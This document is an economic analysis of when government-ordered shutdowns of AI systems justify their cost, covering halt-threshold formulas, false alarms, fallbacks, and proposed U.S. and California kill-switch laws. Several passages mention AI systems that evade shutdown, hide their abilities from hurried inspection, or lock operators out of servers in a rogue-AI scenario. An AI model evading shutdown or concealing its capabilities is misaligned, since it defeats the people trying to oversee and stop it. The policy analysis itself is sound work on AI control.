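Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is the expected value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best choice would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, the best level of spending was zero in 33.1 percent of runs and averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across all runs. Allowing for risks of up to 10 percent cut the share of runs with zero spending to 12.8 percent.

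The large shares of GDP look too high even on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a benefit worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefits. By the same arithmetic, the first dollar of spending in the baseline returns about 40 cents. Jones labelled the paper version 0.5, so he may have changed this since. Spending would still be worthwhile at a risk of 5 percent, the lower of the two median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that he cites.

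His assumptions about effectiveness matter more for a halt than his final percentages do. If $100 billion spent on a halt reduced the risk no more than $100 billion of spending does in his baseline, it would remove about 0.1 percent of the risk instead of half. The probability needed to justify the spending on a threat to every American life would then be about 3 percent instead of 0.006 percent, a nearly 500-fold increase.

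Jones's earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, weighs the risk of catastrophe against faster growth. The newsletter Platypus Economics illustrates the tradeoff with an economy that grows by 10 percent a year while running a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe had happened. The gamble is worth taking if each percentage rise in income always adds the same amount to well-being, but not if extra wealth eventually adds little. In that second case, larger risks become acceptable again if AI also cures diseases. The newsletter notes that Jones is now on leave at the AI company Anthropic and that he wrote both papers before the move.

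That argument mostly concerns permanent halts, but it can also raise the cost of a short one. If AI were about to raise growth to 10 percent, a month's delay would leave output about 0.8 percent lower in every later year. At today's GDP, that is about $260 billion a year, more than the whole estimate for a thirty-day halt.

### Tiny probabilities and repeated alarms

With $3.4 quadrillion at stake, almost any suspicion can justify a halt. A seven-day halt costing $50 billion is justified if the chance of a real danger is at least 1 in 34,000, but nobody can tell that chance from 1 in 340,000. A government that ordered a halt every month on evidence at that threshold would do so for about 2,800 years, on average, before one met a real danger.

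Ignoring small probabilities would also be a mistake. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, a $100 billion halt that prevented half the harm would save 170,000 American lives on average, at about $590,000 each. Platypus Economics estimates that airbags, which few people object to, cost about $1.2 million for each life they save.

Much of the trouble comes from the probability people put into the formula. The Indian Express reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is about 0.08 percent a month, or about 14 times the 0.006 percent threshold. The formula would therefore seem to justify a halt this month and every month after.

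But *r* should count only the harm that a halt prevents for good. If the same systems return unchanged after thirty days, so does the danger. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that people would use the month to find a lasting fix. Then *r* is 0.01 and the bar is about 0.3 percent, which the halt does not meet. A general belief that AI is dangerous is therefore a poor reason for a short halt. A much better reason is evidence that a specific system is about to do harm and that switching it off would prevent it.

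Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that people should examine the routes to catastrophe, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking probabilities. Its writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, and their doubt that AI acts on its own motives could be wrong. Their advice is still sound, because officials can check a described route but not a bare number.

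False alarms are less of a problem at the higher bars. At a 10 percent bar, nine in ten halts are mistakes, but the tenth prevents $1 trillion of harm, enough to cover the cost of all ten. This holds only if each halt is as effective as the last. If firms grew tired of false alarms and compliance fell until a halt prevented a quarter of the harm instead of half, the bar would double to 20 percent. Repeated halts could also push firms to keep better fallbacks, which would lower *C* and therefore the bar. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

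### Guessing the harm

*L* and *r* are both guesses, and an error in either makes the bar wrong by the same factor. The Playbook's two cases for lost electricity are $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion. If a halt costs $100 billion and prevents half the harm, the bar is 24 percent for the smaller loss and 5 percent for the larger.

An estimator can still help by checking whether the guesses would change the decision. Officials should order the halt under either guess if they put the danger at 40 percent, and under neither if they put it at 2 percent. At 10 percent, the decision depends on the size of the harm, so they should spend their time estimating it.

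The share of the harm that a halt would prevent, *r*, may be the hardest value to estimate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. If a $100 billion halt prevented only 5 percent of a $2 trillion harm, it would break even only if the harm were certain to occur without it. A halt could therefore be hardest to justify for the most dangerous systems, unless officials act before those systems can evade them.

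### Halting briefly to find out

A short halt can be worth its cost because of what people learn during it. Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance of $2 trillion of harm, which is below the 10 percent needed to justify a $100 billion halt. They could first order a one-day halt, at a cost of $10 billion, while investigators establish whether the danger is real, and then order the long halt only if it is. On average, this would cost $10 billion plus 5 percent of $100 billion, or $15 billion, and prevent $50 billion of harm.

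This plan lowers the threshold from 10 percent to about 1 percent, or to about 2 percent if investigators missed half of the real dangers.

A one-day halt fails if investigators can't learn anything in a day. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the U.S. Congress, would give them something to examine by requiring a company that received an order to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and telemetry (records of its activity). But a system that hides its abilities could pass a hurried inspection. A one-day halt might also lead investors and firms to prepare for a long one, which would raise its cost above $10 billion.

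### Who pays and who is protected

The formula adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. In June 2026, the American order took two Anthropic models offline everywhere. Britain had no part in the decision, but British users lost access without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out.

Suppose a halt costs Americans $100 billion and people abroad $50 billion. If the danger threatens only the United States, an American government that ignores foreigners would order a halt once the probability of the danger reached 10 percent, while the threshold would be 15 percent if everyone were counted. If the danger would do another $2 trillion of harm abroad, the threshold counting everyone is 7.5 percent, and the same government would be too slow to act.

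A halt would also cause some deaths. In the high case of the worked estimate, about 500 Americans die in a thirty-day halt from slower emergency care. Compensation could repay firms for lost sales, but it couldn't make up for these deaths. At the 0.006 percent bar, the halt saves 10,000 lives on average, but it actually saves either nobody or 170 million people. Even though the average favours the halt, many people would reasonably want more evidence before accepting near-certain deaths for such a small chance of saving lives.

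### How laws treat the cost

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down all training and all copies of a model that they controlled. A developer carrying out a shutdown would have had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety.

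The clause set no limit on the disruption and didn't require anyone to estimate it. It also left the judgement to the developer, who knows the model well but may know little about which hospitals rely on it. A separate clause would have made developers describe in advance their conditions for ordering a full shutdown, which could have included how much evidence they would need. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

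The federal AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses the cost of a halt. When the homeland security secretary writes the rules on what companies must be able to switch off, the secretary has to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system. But an emergency order only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That standard doesn't mention the cost of the order, though a court might read cost into "proportionate".

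The bill's trigger is ten deaths or $100 million of damage, which are equivalent at $10 million a life. That harm has already happened by the time officials act, so a halt can't prevent it. If the next incident would be just as large and a halt would prevent half of it, the halt is worth at most $50 million. That could justify suspending some accounts, but the lowest estimate for the cost of a one-day national halt is $1.5 billion. A larger response needs evidence that greater harm is coming.

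ITPro describes two other federal proposals and mentions no duty to weigh the cost of a shutdown in either. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name.

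California's newer proposal comes closest to setting a standard of evidence. On 16 November 2026 the state published recommendations from Newsom's panel that would let officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to act itself. The recommendations need legislation to take effect.

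The rule on least restrictive measures serves the same purpose as the earlier comparison between a halt and slowing a model down. The evidence standard fits the formula less well, because it stays the same whatever the halt costs. If "compelling" means more likely than not, officials could not order a $10 billion halt to prevent a 30 percent chance of $2 trillion in harm, even though the expected harm is $600 billion. But a high fixed standard protects against officials who exaggerate a danger, and judges would find it easier to apply than a ratio of two rough estimates.

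### The argument over kill switches

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the University of Florida's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* that a kill switch wouldn't fix the problem its supporters fear and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They favor rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. In their opening scenario, a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of its own servers, so a switch on those servers might do nothing, which would mean a low *r* in the formula.

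Their second claim needs an extra term. Let *q* be the probability that the halt itself causes a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent:

$$p > \frac{C + qL}{rL}$$

If a $100 billion halt had a 1 in 10,000 chance (*q*) of itself killing every American, its expected cost would rise by $340 billion, and the probability of an equally deadly AI disaster needed to justify it would rise from 0.006 to 0.026 percent. Anyone who justifies a halt with tiny probabilities of disaster therefore also has to count the tiny probabilities that the halt causes one. However, a halt that killed everyone is very hard to imagine, so *q* is probably much smaller for extinction than for a $2 trillion disaster. A 1 percent chance that a halt did $2 trillion of damage would raise the probability needed to justify it against a disaster of that size from 10 to 12 percent.

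CyberScoop carries a related objection, that a mandatory switch is a backdoor, a deliberate way into a system that attackers could also find. That risk exists whether or not a government ever uses the switch. If attackers had a 1 percent chance each year of setting off a seven-day halt that cost $50 billion, the switch would cost an average of $500 million a year. This cost counts against building the switch but has no bearing on whether to use an existing one in a particular emergency.

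Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the ability to shut AI systems down may need to be mandatory. According to the Indian Express, he said that most AI companies already have some way of doing this and that lawmakers should debate the technical requirements, verification and enforcement. The ability to halt can be worth having even if most halts are not worth ordering. The case for it depends on how precisely a company can halt its systems, because stopping one dangerous function loses much less than turning everything off.

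Lieu draws the same lesson from the June order, complaining that the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". That complaint supports his bill's milder steps more than a full shutdown. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would order a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. What the order shuts off largely determines *C* and *r*. Who decides matters because officials may not feel the costs in proportion to their size. An official who failed to stop a catastrophe would face an inquiry, while thousands of small firms that lost a week's work to a halt might never trace the loss to her. That would tempt her to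 order a halt on too little evidence. If the halt caused visible deaths in hospitals, she might be tempted to demand too much. Publishing an estimate of *C* before any emergency would make both mistakes easier to spot.

### What a tested fallback is worth

A fallback lowers the cost of a halt, which can make a halt worth ordering when it otherwise wouldn't be. In the worked estimate, a thirty-day halt that includes older machine learning costs $404 billion if banks have to rebuild their fixed rules for approving payments, and $192 billion if the rules are ready. If the harm would be $2 trillion and a halt would prevent half of it, the probability of harm needed to justify the halt is about 40 percent without the rules and 19 percent with them. The table gives the expected loss, including the cost of any halt, when officials make the better choice between halting and not halting.

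| Probability that the danger is real | Rules not ready | Rules ready | What the rules save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No halt, $200 billion | No halt, $200 billion | Nothing |
| 30% | No halt, $600 billion | Halt, $492 billion | $108 billion |
| 50% | Halt, $904 billion | Halt, $692 billion | $212 billion |

If the country had a 1 percent chance each year of facing a danger in the middle row, having the rules ready would be worth about $1.1 billion a year, not counting the savings when a bank's AI fails by accident.

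Suppose banks have rules on file but nobody knows whether they work, and there is a 50 percent chance that they do. The halt's expected cost is then $298 billion. If the probability of danger is 30 percent, the halt prevents $300 billion of harm on average, so ordering it yields an average net gain of only $2 billion. If a test had already settled whether the rules work, officials would order the halt only if they did, for a net gain of $108 billion. The average net gain would then be $54 billion, so the test is worth about $52 billion, even if nobody repairs rules that fail.
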